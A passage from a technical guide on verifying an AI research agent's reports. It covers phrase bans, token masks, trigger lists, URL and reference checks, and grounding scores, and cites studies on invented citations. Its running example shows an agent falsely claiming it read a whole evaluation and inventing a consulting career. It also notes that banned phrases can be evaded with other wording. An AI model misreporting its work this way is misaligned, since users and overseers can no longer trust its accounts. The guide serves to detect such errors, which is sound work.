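where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the samples, the forbidden word appeared 5% of the time when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. Naming the word sometimes backfired: in 27% of the failures, the instruction raised the word's probability.

A question with a one-word answer leaves a model few alternatives to the banned wording, and larger models writing full sentences will obey more often. A ban on "in my experience" is still likely to be weakest when a user has just asked about the agent's experience.

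A program can search the finished draft for listed words and phrases and report every match, so that the agent can check or rewrite the sentence. Finding the matches doesn't depend on the agent following instructions, but the patterns are hard to write. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a list of hedges and boosters with rules that an agent's list also needs. The program matched whole words, so that "may" did not match inside "maybe", and it counted "seems" and "seemed" as matches for "seem". It ignored a match if a word such as "not" or "never" was among the three words before it. That rule can still miss a negation. In "I did not read the evaluation in full", the word "not" comes four words before "in full", so a pattern for "in full" would flag the sentence even though it honestly admits the evaluation wasn't fully read.

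The other two places are in the writing process. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next one. A mask sets the scores of certain tokens to minus infinity before writing begins, so the software can never pick them.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested masks with the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. The test used 194 Italian cards and two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The rules also forbid related forms of the words, so a program reduced each forbidden word to its stem or dictionary form. It then masked every token that began with one of these forms or was itself the beginning of one.

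The masks banned an average of 469 of 262,145 tokens per card, less than 0.2% of the vocabulary, but those tokens can include some of the most common words in the language. For example, the mask for a card that forbids the exclamation "per la miseria" covered 2,171 tokens, including prepositions and articles such as "per" (for) and "la" (the), and unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width). A mask built the same way for "in my experience" would stop an agent from writing "in 2024" or "my search".

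*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with banning overused phrases. If a model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the token "cat" to block the word also blocks every other word that starts with that token. With 8,000 banned patterns, the writing-quality score of a Gemma model fell from about 68 to 28 out of 100.

The alternative is to check words as the model writes them. In Candussio and colleagues' "online" version, the program compares each word with the forbidden forms once the model has completed it. If the word matches, the program goes back to its first token, blocks that token at that position only, and lets the model continue. On the "per la miseria" card, the model could still use "per" and "la", and the program went back only if the model produced a word such as "meraviglia" (wonder).

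Candussio and colleagues counted a violation whenever a description contained a forbidden word or a word with the same stem or dictionary form. With the online check, none of Gemma's descriptions contained violations, compared with about 7% with an instruction in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the online check left violations in 0.5% of descriptions without reasoning and 1.5% with reasoning.

But the researchers counted violations with the same language tools that enforced the ban. If those tools fail to recognize two forms of a word as related, both the ban and the count miss the second form. Gemma's count of zero therefore shows that the mechanism worked as designed, but some related words may still have appeared in the output.

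Paech and colleagues apply the same backtracking to whole phrases and to sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". Their program can make a phrase less likely without forbidding it, by multiplying the probability of the phrase's first token by $10^{-10s}$, where the developer sets the strength $s$ between 0 and 1. In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. With $s = 0.2$, the word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005, so the model still writes "tapestry". The method suppressed all the listed patterns at full strength, but it slowed output by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, and a list of a few dozen phrases should slow output much less.

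A mask that stops the model from writing a listed phrase can't trigger a check, because the phrase never appears. It can even hide an unsupported claim. A model that can't write "in my experience advising councils" may write "having advised several councils", and the invented career then reaches the user without the phrase that would have prompted a check. Searching the finished text is usually a better way to screen claims. It works with any model, covers the whole sentence, and leaves the decision to a check against evidence.

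### When the words go but the habit stays

Ikeda and Ishikawa first gave Lita, the companion agent from the previous section, a one-line instruction not to become poem-like. Its messages remained too poetic, so they added an explicit list of banned expressions with worked examples, and revised it again three days later. The ban was in daily use and named nine expressions. It applied to Lita's messages but not to the first-person account that Lita kept of its own changes, so the two can be compared.

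| Text | Share containing a named expression | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies (ban applied) | 1.1% | 5.35 |
| Lita's unprompted messages (ban applied) | 0.9% | 5.46 |
| Lita's self-account (no ban) | 17.4% | 10.62 |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 2.50 |

The expressions named in the ban almost disappeared where it applied. Words for sounds and other sensations, which the ban did not mention, stayed at slightly more than twice the users' rate, and one user complained that Lita had a strong fixation on sound. The model followed the ban on words better than the ban on ellipses, which still appeared in 13.0% of replies although the instructions forbade them.

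The comparison is not a controlled experiment. A note about what Lita has noticed calls for sensory language more than a chat reply does, which may explain part of the gap between 17.4% and 1%. For the same reason, we can't tell from the table whether the ban also reduced the unlisted words. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude only that obeying a word list is not the same as changing a writing style.

In the Taboo experiment, the forbidden list did not include the target word, even though using it reveals the answer. gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 4.1% of its descriptions when it reasoned first with no ban in force, and in 12.4% under the online check. Blocking the listed words apparently pushed the model towards a worse word that was not on the list.

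A model's verbal habit can persist despite a list because the habit comes from training, which the list doesn't change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models began often mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI traced this to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to creature metaphors. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company gave Codex an instruction against mentioning goblins.

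OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics alongside goblins and gremlins, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A list of only goblins and gremlins would have missed the other tics, and extending it to every creature would have flagged legitimate uses of "frog".

An agent that bans "in my experience" can fail in the same way, by using different words to claim a career it never had. A drop in listed phrases therefore doesn't show that the agent makes fewer unsupported claims. To measure that, the developer has to count unsupported claims before and after introducing the list. It may also help to forbid the kind of claim instead of the phrase, as the instruction in Chen's experiment did.

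### Running a trigger list

A list can serve as a trigger for review, narrowing a large set of records to a few that someone then reads. In August 2026, a developer noticed that an agent with an external memory had denied remembering any earlier conversation, even though its prompt contained a message the developer had sent six days before. To see how common this was, the developer ran a pattern search for such denials over 88 calls whose prompts contained stored memories. The search returned two matches, and reading them showed that one was a false hit.

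The search was still useful because it left two calls to read instead of 88. But the developer did not measure how many denials it missed, so one real denial in 88 calls is a minimum, not an estimate of the true rate. The wording alone could not have settled either case, since "I have no memory of previous conversations" is true of an agent without a memory store and false of one whose prompt contains those conversations.

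The bus report shows what a trigger list catches and misses. Suppose a program checks the six claims, after splitting, against a list containing "I read", "caused", "led to", "in my experience", "studies show" and "should now work". Suppose the report also quotes a bus driver from the council's evaluation: "In my experience, Mondays are the busiest."

| Text | Match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C1: "I read the council's evaluation in full" | "I read" | Goes to the log, which contradicts it |
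| C2: "ridership rose 12%" | None | Missed |
| C3: "free fares caused the rise" | "caused" | Goes to a comparison with the evaluation |
| C4: "a university study found the same" | None | Missed |
| C5: "the town has about 90,000 people" | None | Missed |
| C6: "in my experience advising councils, such trials are popular" | "in my experience" | Goes to the session history, which contradicts it |
| The driver's quoted remark | "in my experience" | False hit |

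The list finds three of the six unsupported claims, and three of its four matches are correct. It misses C2 and C5 because they are plain statements of fact with no unusual words. It misses C4 because "a university study found" does not match "studies show". Adding "study found" would catch C4, but would also match every study that the agent cites correctly. How many of these extra checks are worthwhile depends on how common unsupported claims are (see "Setting thresholds and calibrating the scores").

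Running the list before splitting sentences into claims would work better here. C2 shares a sentence with C3, and C5 shares one with C6. If a match sends the whole sentence to the stronger check, both plain claims go along with their neighbours, and only C4 gets through. The plain claims are caught only because they happen to share sentences with claims that match, but unsupported claims may well cluster, and sending the whole sentence adds little work.

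Quotations such as the driver's remark need their own rule. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* did not exclude quoted text from its matches because its models rarely quoted anything. A research agent quotes often, so its program should ignore self-attribution triggers inside quotation marks and instead check that the quoted words appear in the cited source. Without that check, the program would miss a remark from a driver the agent had invented.

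### Checking names, numbers and dates against the evidence

A program can also use the evidence as a list of allowed items, the reverse of a blocklist, and flag any name, number or date in the report that the evidence lacks. It extracts these items from each claim, converts them to a standard form so that "1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million", and searches for them in the cited document or, if the claim has no source, in the whole log.

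This check finds details that the model made up, but not real details that it misused. In the bus report, it catches C5 because no figure near 90,000 appears in the log. It passes C2 because "12%" appears in the evaluation, even though that figure covers only three routes. It would also pass "I read all 40 pages" if the evaluation included its page count. It can't assess C3, which contains no details to compare.

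*Humanized but Still True?* (2026), a study of programs that rewrite machine-made text to look human, built a checker of this type that starts from the source text. It flags names, numbers, dates and quotations in the source that the rewrite has changed or dropped. This finds omissions, whereas an agent looking for unsupported claims has to work in the opposite direction, starting from its own report. Matching presents much the same difficulties in both directions.

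In 40 pairs of texts, the checker flagged 31 items, and a reviewer judged 26 of the flags correct. Two of the other five were exact conversions, such as "two decades" rewritten as "twenty years", which were flagged because the checker's rules count any rounding or change of unit as an alteration. The reviewer also found two altered items that the checker had not extracted. These figures may overstate the checker's accuracy, because the reviewer was the AI assistant that had written the checker, and the pairs came from the material used to develop it.

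An agent's program can allow for rounding, accepting "12%" if the evaluation gave a rise of 11.8%. But every allowance makes accidental matches more likely, and a long document contains so many numbers that an invented "12" may match a page number or a date. Requiring the same unit and a similar subject nearby reduces this risk. The program may also wrongly flag a sum of two figures from the evaluation, because the total doesn't appear there, so it also has to search the log for the calculation.

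Paraphrase is harder, because no conversion table covers it. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether a model that changes one fact in a scientific manuscript also updates the passages that depend on it. A program first looks for the new value or a listed alternative wording. It rejected the revision in 431 difficult cases, but 295 of these (68.4%) were rewordings that a careful reader would have accepted. The benchmark therefore sends rejected revisions to a language model, which judges whether they state the new fact in other words.

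An agent can handle its flags the same way, so that a failed match leads to a closer reading instead of a deletion. But a successful match should not end the check. If it did, C2 would pass the first step and never reach the model that could have noticed the missing words "on the three trial routes".

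## Checking that a cited source exists

The word list missed C4, "a university study found the same", but an agent can catch it by trying to open the cited address. An agent should check that a source exists before checking whether it supports a claim, because if the source is missing, there is no text to compare with the claim. The check also takes little compute, because a program can do most of it without a language model.

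The program looks for the cited address in the log and then requests the page from the server. If the request fails, it searches a web archive for old copies. If the citation gives a title, authors or an identifier, the program also compares them with a bibliographic record.

### Looking for the address in the log

The program should search the results of the agent's tool calls, not the calls themselves, because an address the agent guessed appears in the call even if the request failed. The program also has to allow for redirects. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark for how web agents cope with blocked pages, counts a source as opened if the record contains either its address or the one it redirected to. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, checks cited sources against the agent's browsing history in the same way.

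If no tool returned the address or the page's text, the claim is unsupported even if the address works, because the agent can't have taken evidence from a page it never received. The remaining tests show whether the address is live, dead or invented. The agent can read a live page and may find an archived copy of a dead one, but it has to remove an invented address. Addresses that appear only in search results need these tests too, because search indexes contain dead pages.

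Developers can also make invented addresses less likely. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, lets the agent open only addresses that a search returned and instructs it to cite the ID numbers of returned passages. If the software fills in the address for each ID, the model never writes an address. The model can still cite the wrong ID, but a program can easily reject an ID that doesn't exist.

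### Invented and stale addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often cited web addresses fail. They counted an address as non-resolving if the connection failed or the server returned an error code other than 403 ("forbidden"), which many sites use to turn away automated visitors. They then looked for each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classed the address as stale, meaning that the page once existed but has gone. If it had no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated, or invented.

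Across ten models tested on 100 research questions, between 5% and 18% of the web addresses each model cited did not resolve, and between 3% and 13% were invented. These ranges are based on 23,269 addresses. The paper's abstract gives 53,090, which appears to be the total for all 23 models in the dataset.

Two deep-research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for eight models with a simpler search function. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects one product rather than deep research in general. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of those it supplied, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not see inside either system.

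The proportion of failed addresses that are stale rather than invented helps to locate the fault. About 65% of the failed addresses from OpenAI's agent were stale, which suggests an outdated search index. Four of OpenAI's search models had only invented addresses among their failures, as one would expect if the models were writing addresses from memory. A fresher index would help the agent but not those four models.

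Models that gave more web addresses did not give more reliable ones. On a second set of 2,177 expert questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 addresses per question, and 8.5% of them did not resolve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3 per question, with 9.4% not resolving, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, with 4.2% not resolving. Three models are too few to show that giving more addresses causes a higher failure rate. The researchers also took these addresses from the source lists that the providers' search tools returned, which may include pages the answers never cited.

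Newer models seem to do better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) found that every link from GPT-5.4 worked, as did 97.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. This study used different questions and a different rule for what counts as a working link, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly.

A web address with no archived copy may still be real. The Wayback Machine has never covered the whole web, and its gaps may be growing. According to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), major newspapers are blocking it as well as local ones. A town newspaper's deleted article about free buses could easily look invented. The agent should therefore report that it could not find the source, not that the source never existed.

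### Correcting addresses with urlhealth

Rao and colleagues turned their procedure into a small program, urlhealth, that an agent can call as a tool. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the program requests a web address and labels it "live" if the server returns code 200 (success). If the server returns 404 (not found), the program searches the Wayback Machine and labels the address "dead" if there is a copy and "likely hallucinated" if there is none. It labels the address "unknown" if the server returns any other code or the connection fails.

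The researchers gave the tool to three models answering 435 of the expert questions. The models could check the addresses they cited and replace the bad ones over several rounds.

| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

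The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as invented, compared with 0.6% in the table. The 0.6% covers its final answers, while the 1.8% is a share of all the addresses it proposed, which may include some it later dropped. That would explain the gap for GPT-5.1, but not for Claude, which had a lower failure rate among proposed addresses (0.5%) than in its final answers. The paper doesn't reconcile the two counts. On either count, fewer than 2.5% of each model's addresses were known to be bad.

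The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad. An agent therefore needs a limit on correction rounds (see "Acting on a flagged claim and keeping it out of memory"). The experiment also did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model that has to replace a dead address could pick any live page on the same subject, which would remove the flag but leave the claim unsupported.

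### Addresses that no automatic test settles

The 10% to 20% of addresses labelled unknown come mostly from sites that block automated visitors, limit their requests or require payment. Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses from their main experiment in a real browser. Of these, 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a block or paywall on a working site, and 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown addresses were dead in the self-correction test, roughly another 1% to 2% of all addresses in that test would be dead, which is more than the share known to have failed in the final answers.

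Rao and colleagues count the blocked pages as not dead, but a block shows only that the site is running. A server may refuse a request before it looks for the page, so an invented address on a publisher's site can produce the same refusal as a real one. The urlhealth tool also labels an address on an invented domain as unknown, because the connection fails and it searches the archive only after a 404. A program can catch many invented domains by checking whether they are registered.

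The program can resolve many of the other cases by checking the agent's log. If a tool returned the page's text while the agent was working, the page existed, even if the program's later request for it fails.

Code 200 is not conclusive either. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random, non-existent addresses on about 1,500 sites. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned 200, often with their homepage or an error message. On such a site, urlhealth would label an invented address live. Zhang also requested 4,795 addresses cited in answers to expert questions. Of the responses with code 200, 23.2% lacked the page's main content, according to a language model's labels. Some contained only a bot check, and others contained an empty frame that a browser fills in by running scripts.

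These bad responses can also mislead the later check of whether a source supports a claim. Zhang had a model compare claims with the current versions of pages that had once supported them. When every HTTP 200 response counted as the real page, 21.9% of the claims appeared to have lost their support. When the unusable responses were excluded, the figure was 5.8%.

Simple rules catch most unusable responses. Zhang's program flags a response if it redirects to the homepage, resembles the site's answer to a random address, or contains fewer than 930 characters of text. On a reviewed sample, these rules caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. The share caught fell to 79% when Zhang left out the random addresses, which the rules find easily. An agent can then open only the flagged pages in a full browser. In a simulation, this took an average of 5.8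 seconds per page, compared with 20.6 seconds when every page was opened in the browser, and recovered about as much usable content.

### Matching a reference to its record

A citation to a paper or book may have no web address, or may combine a working address with the wrong title or authors. The program therefore searches bibliographic databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and compares the citation's other details with the record it finds. If the citation has an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), the program also checks that the identifier leads to the same work.

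In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method on 24,518 responses. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They then searched four databases for each title, reviewed close matches by hand, and compared the identifier, journal, year and authors. In 55.4% of responses the title matched no known paper, and 14.9% of responses were correct in every field.

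For the five models released in 2026, these figures were 35.3% and 31.8%. GPT-5.5 was correct in every field in 48.1% of responses. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reference in only 10.2% of responses, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of its references. These rates apply to models writing references from memory, and an agent that copies references from search results should do much better.

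The authors' names were the most revealing detail. Among references to a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. The model typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes another reference checker, also found that mismatched authors exposed invented references most often, and that a similar title was weak evidence that a reference was real. Some references in Topaz and colleagues' study paired a real title with an unrelated paper's identifier, so a program that checks only whether an identifier works would accept them.

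But existing checkers flag many real references too. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on three documents with 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
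| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

Almost a third of these references were bad. If only 20 in 1,000 were bad, Hallucinator, at the same rates, would correctly flag about 18 of them and wrongly flag 386 good ones. Some of the errors arose when the checkers extracted references from PDF files, a step an agent can skip by passing the title and authors directly. Gaps in the databases are harder to avoid. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references and found that even papers written before language models were in wide use had some references with no match. They therefore counted only the increase over that earlier rate, and estimated that papers in four large collections would contain 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method estimates a total across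 many papers and cannot show whether a particular reference is real.

When a reference fails to match, the agent should therefore search again rather than delete it immediately. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. The council's evaluation in the bus report would probably also fail to match, because scholarly databases rarely list local government documents. The log shows that the agent opened 12 pages of the evaluation, which is much better evidence that the document exists.

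### Real sources that do not support the claim

C4 fails these tests because no search returned its address, the server has no such page, and the archive has no copy. If a new search finds no university study of the trial, the agent has nothing to cite.

C2 and C3 pass because the evaluation they cite exists, even though it supports neither claim as written. Citations that don't support their claims are far more common than dead links. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, 94% to 100% of the links from 11 commercial models worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) judged that 30.6% of the 761,495 citations whose pages they could retrieve misrepresented the source. To find these errors, a checker has to read the page and compare it with the claim (see "Scoring whether the cited evidence supports the claim").

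## Scoring whether the cited evidence supports the claim

C2 and C3 cite a document that exists, so the agent next compares each claim with the evaluation's text. A grounding score, $s(e, c)$, rates from 0 to 1 how strongly evidence $e$ supports a claim $c$. It estimates entailment. A text entails a claim when anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. "Ridership rose 12% on the three trial routes" does not entail "ridership rose 12%", because the town's other routes may have lost passengers.

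### From a cited page to a score

A program first gets the text of the cited source. It should use the copy in the agent's log if there is one, because the live page may have changed or may block the program. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a study of citation errors in research systems, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) took source texts from the systems' logs to avoid these problems. The bus agent's log has only 12 of the evaluation's 40 pages, so the program also has to fetch the other 28, which may contain qualifications to what the agent read.

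The program then cuts the text into passages, each a paragraph or two long, and scores every passage against the claim. The score for the whole source $D$ is the highest passage score:

$$s(D, c) = \max_{e \in D} s(e, c)$$

*MiniCheck* uses the same rule when a claim has several source documents, and by default counts the claim as supported if the highest score is above 0.5. The table applies the rule to the bus report, with invented passages and scores.

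| Passage from the evaluation | Score for C2, "ridership rose 12%" | Score for C3, "free fares caused the rise" |
|---|---|---|
| "The rise in ridership coincided with free fares" | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| "On the three trial routes, ridership rose 12%" | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| "The council paid for the trial from its transport budget" | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Highest score | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Averaging the passage scores would give C2 only 0.40, because most of a long document has nothing to do with any one claim. Using the highest score avoids that problem but here accepts C2, which is unsupported. C2 has the same subject, verb and number as the second passage but omits the words that limit the passage's statement to three routes. A strict scorer would give C2 a low score, but many scorers give high scores to such close matches. The agent can guard against this by also checking whether the highest-scoring passage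 restricts its statement to a place, period or group that the claim leaves out.

C3 fails at a cut-off of 0.5 and passes at 0.4, so the result depends on the chosen cut-off (see "Setting thresholds and calibrating the scores").

A long source is also more likely to get a high score by accident, because it has more passages. Suppose a scorer wrongly finds support in 2% of irrelevant passages. Over 40 irrelevant passages, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%, if the mistakes are independent. Searching for the few most relevant passages and scoring only those reduces the risk. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked claims from research agents this way.

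To score a whole answer, the program can take the mean or the minimum of its claim scores. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.905 and the minimum is 0.05. The mean is useful for comparing systems over many reports, but it hides the one claim that could mislead the user. The minimum reveals that claim, but longer reports are more likely to get a low minimum by mistake. If the scorer wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, a report with 20 supported claims has an 88% chance of at least one flag. An agent does better to keep the scores separate and deal with each claim on its own.

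### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer computes the fraction of the claim's words that appear in the passage. C3 has seven words, "free fares caused the rise in ridership". The passage "The rise in ridership coincided with free fares" contains six of them, so it scores 0.86. "Free fares did not cause the rise in ridership" also scores 0.86, although it contradicts the claim. "Abolishing tickets brought more passengers" supports the claim but scores zero. Word overlap can help find passages worth reading, but it can't show whether they support the claim.

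A small entailment model does better. Developers train it on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and it returns a probability for each label. The probability of entailment is the grounding score. *MiniCheck* merges contradiction and neutral into "unsupported", but an agent should keep them separate, as in the self-attribution check, because it can use the source to correct a contradicted claim.

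Entailment models trained on short pairs often struggle when support depends on several sentences. Specialised checkers such as *MiniCheck* address this through their training data. For *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both together, and then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving one sentence out produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to check every fact, because a general resemblance between claim and document doesn't predict the label. The best version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 in 2024 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

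The last option is to give a large language model the evidence and the claim and ask whether the evidence supports the claim. Such a model can read a long document whole and follow instructions, such as to reject a claim that drops a qualifier. But it may be too lenient if it wrote the claim (see "Asking the model to review its own text").

Some systems combine scorers. Zhan and colleagues ran an entailment model and then a language model, and reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. Both sets contain short, tidy claims, so accuracy is likely to be lower on an agent's own reports.

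### Accuracy and cost in 2026

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests scorers on claims that people have labelled. Its test set now has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims flagged, so guessing gives 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that, as of November 2026, the best single model scored 79.45%. Their own company's system, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, a difference far too small to matter.

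Balanced accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a scorer makes. Two of the three models in GauntletScore, when used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 claims were unsupported, a scorer with those rates would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag about 105 supported claims, so 24% of its flags would be correct. The third, a large general-purpose model, was stricter. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it caught more unsupported claims than the combined system but also rejected more supported ones, and the two had nearly the same balanced accuracy.

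Results also vary greatly between datasets. GauntletScore reached 91% on one but only 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions and is closer than most datasets to a research agent's work. The six best systems on the public leaderboard all scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA. Problems with the labels may explain some of this. Onweller and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the ranking of the checkers.

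*DeepFact* (2026) deals with this problem by revising its benchmark's labels when an audit finds them wrong. After three further rounds of auditing, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. The paper's checker for claims in research reports scored 83.4%, 14.3 points higher than the best earlier checker for such reports.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of comparisons. According to the *MiniCheck* paper, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. *GANDR* (2026), a system that audits claims in legal answers, makes four model calls per round plus one for each claim. With GPT-5.4, it averaged 13 calls per question, compared with one for an unchecked answer.

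Cost grows more slowly than the number of calls. With GPT-5.4 mini, *GANDR* made 9.8 times as many calls as the unchecked baseline but cost about 2.9 times as much (roughly $2.45 versus $0.85 for 185 questions). It scored 77.8% on a strict measure of accuracy, slightly above the 76.8% that the larger GPT-5.4 achieved without checks for about $3.10.

Cheaper models are only slightly less accurate. When models judged claims about a draft in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 at 5.6 cents per verdict, while Gemini 3 Flash had 0.89 at 0.2 cents. Hobbs and Hinson describe a panel of ten small open-weight judges that came within about 2.9 points of a leading model at 1/64 of the price.

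An agent can use cheap scorers first and send doubtful claims to a stronger one. GauntletScore's two cheaper models jointly accepted 20% of the claims with high confidence, and 98.7% of those judgments were correct. The system sent the other 80% to its most expensive model because Hobbs and Hinson had set it up to favor accuracy over cost.

### A deployed check

NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* documents a check in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for controlling what a chatbot may output. The software prompts a language model to answer yes or no to whether the retrieved passages support the chatbot's response, using only those passages as evidence. It then converts the answer into a score and blocks the response if the score is below 0.5.

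The verdict is yes or no, so the score is either 1 or 0, and moving the cut-off between those values would not change the result. A developer who wanted a stricter check would have to change the prompt or the model. The check returns a number only so that developers can swap in other scorers that give intermediate values.

If the model reaches its token limit before giving a verdict, the software returns 0.0 and blocks the response. NVIDIA warns that this typically happens with reasoning models, which can use all their tokens (1,024 by default) on intermediate steps. Blocking is the safe choice, but a real "no" also returns 0.0, so an agent may delete supported claims because the limit was too low. The agent should record a missing verdict separately and repeat the check with a higher limit.

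The documented prompt also asks for one judgment on the whole response. For the bus report, the result should be a single "no", so the agent would not know which claims to repair. An agent can instead split its report into claims and run a prompt of the same design on each one.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Tianyu Gao and colleagues' 2023 ALCE benchmark measures how well a text cites its sources with two scores, citation recall and citation precision. Despite their names, both scores rate the text, not the accuracy of the system that checks it.

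Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their cited passages. For each statement, a program joins the cited passages and uses an entailment model to check whether they support it. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation counts only if the statement has full support from its citations taken together. Even then, it doesn't count if the passage fails to support the statement alone and the other citations support it without that passage. Take a text with four statements and six citations:

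| Statement | Citations | Result | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A supports it | 1 | A |
| 2 | B, C | Each gives half the support | 1 | B, C |
| 3 | D, E | D supports it alone, and E adds nothing | 1 | D |
| 4 | F | F does not support it | 0 | None |

Citation recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and citation precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. B and C both count because removing either one would leave statement 2 without full support. Citing every available source would tend to raise recall and lower precision, so the benchmark reports both.

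### How well research agents cite

Published figures for how often research agents' citations support their claims range from 7% to 90%, partly because the systems differ and partly because the studies count different things. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) consists of 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A language model extracted each statement and the web address cited for it, merged duplicates, and judged whether the page supported the statement. The share of cited statements that were supported ranged from 78% (OpenAI's) to 90% (Perplexity's) across four research agents, and from 39% to 94% across twelve ordinary models with search tools.

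This measure ignores uncited statements, so a system can score well by citing little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 94% with about 10 supported citations per task, while Google's research agent reached 81% with 111.

Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall instead, so a statement that needed a citation and had none counted as a failure. They tested three leading open-source research systems on 20 of the same tasks. Recall was 58.7% for NVIDIA's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

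The 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for 11 commercial models also reflects strict scoring. Their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that lacked one. If the writer meant it to cover only the last sentence, the program would count the others as failures. The judging model also scored uncertain cases as zero.

That study's clearest result comes from varying the limit on tool calls, because the judging method stayed the same. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources. An agent's long research runs therefore need the most checking, even though their citations look as good as those from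 short runs.

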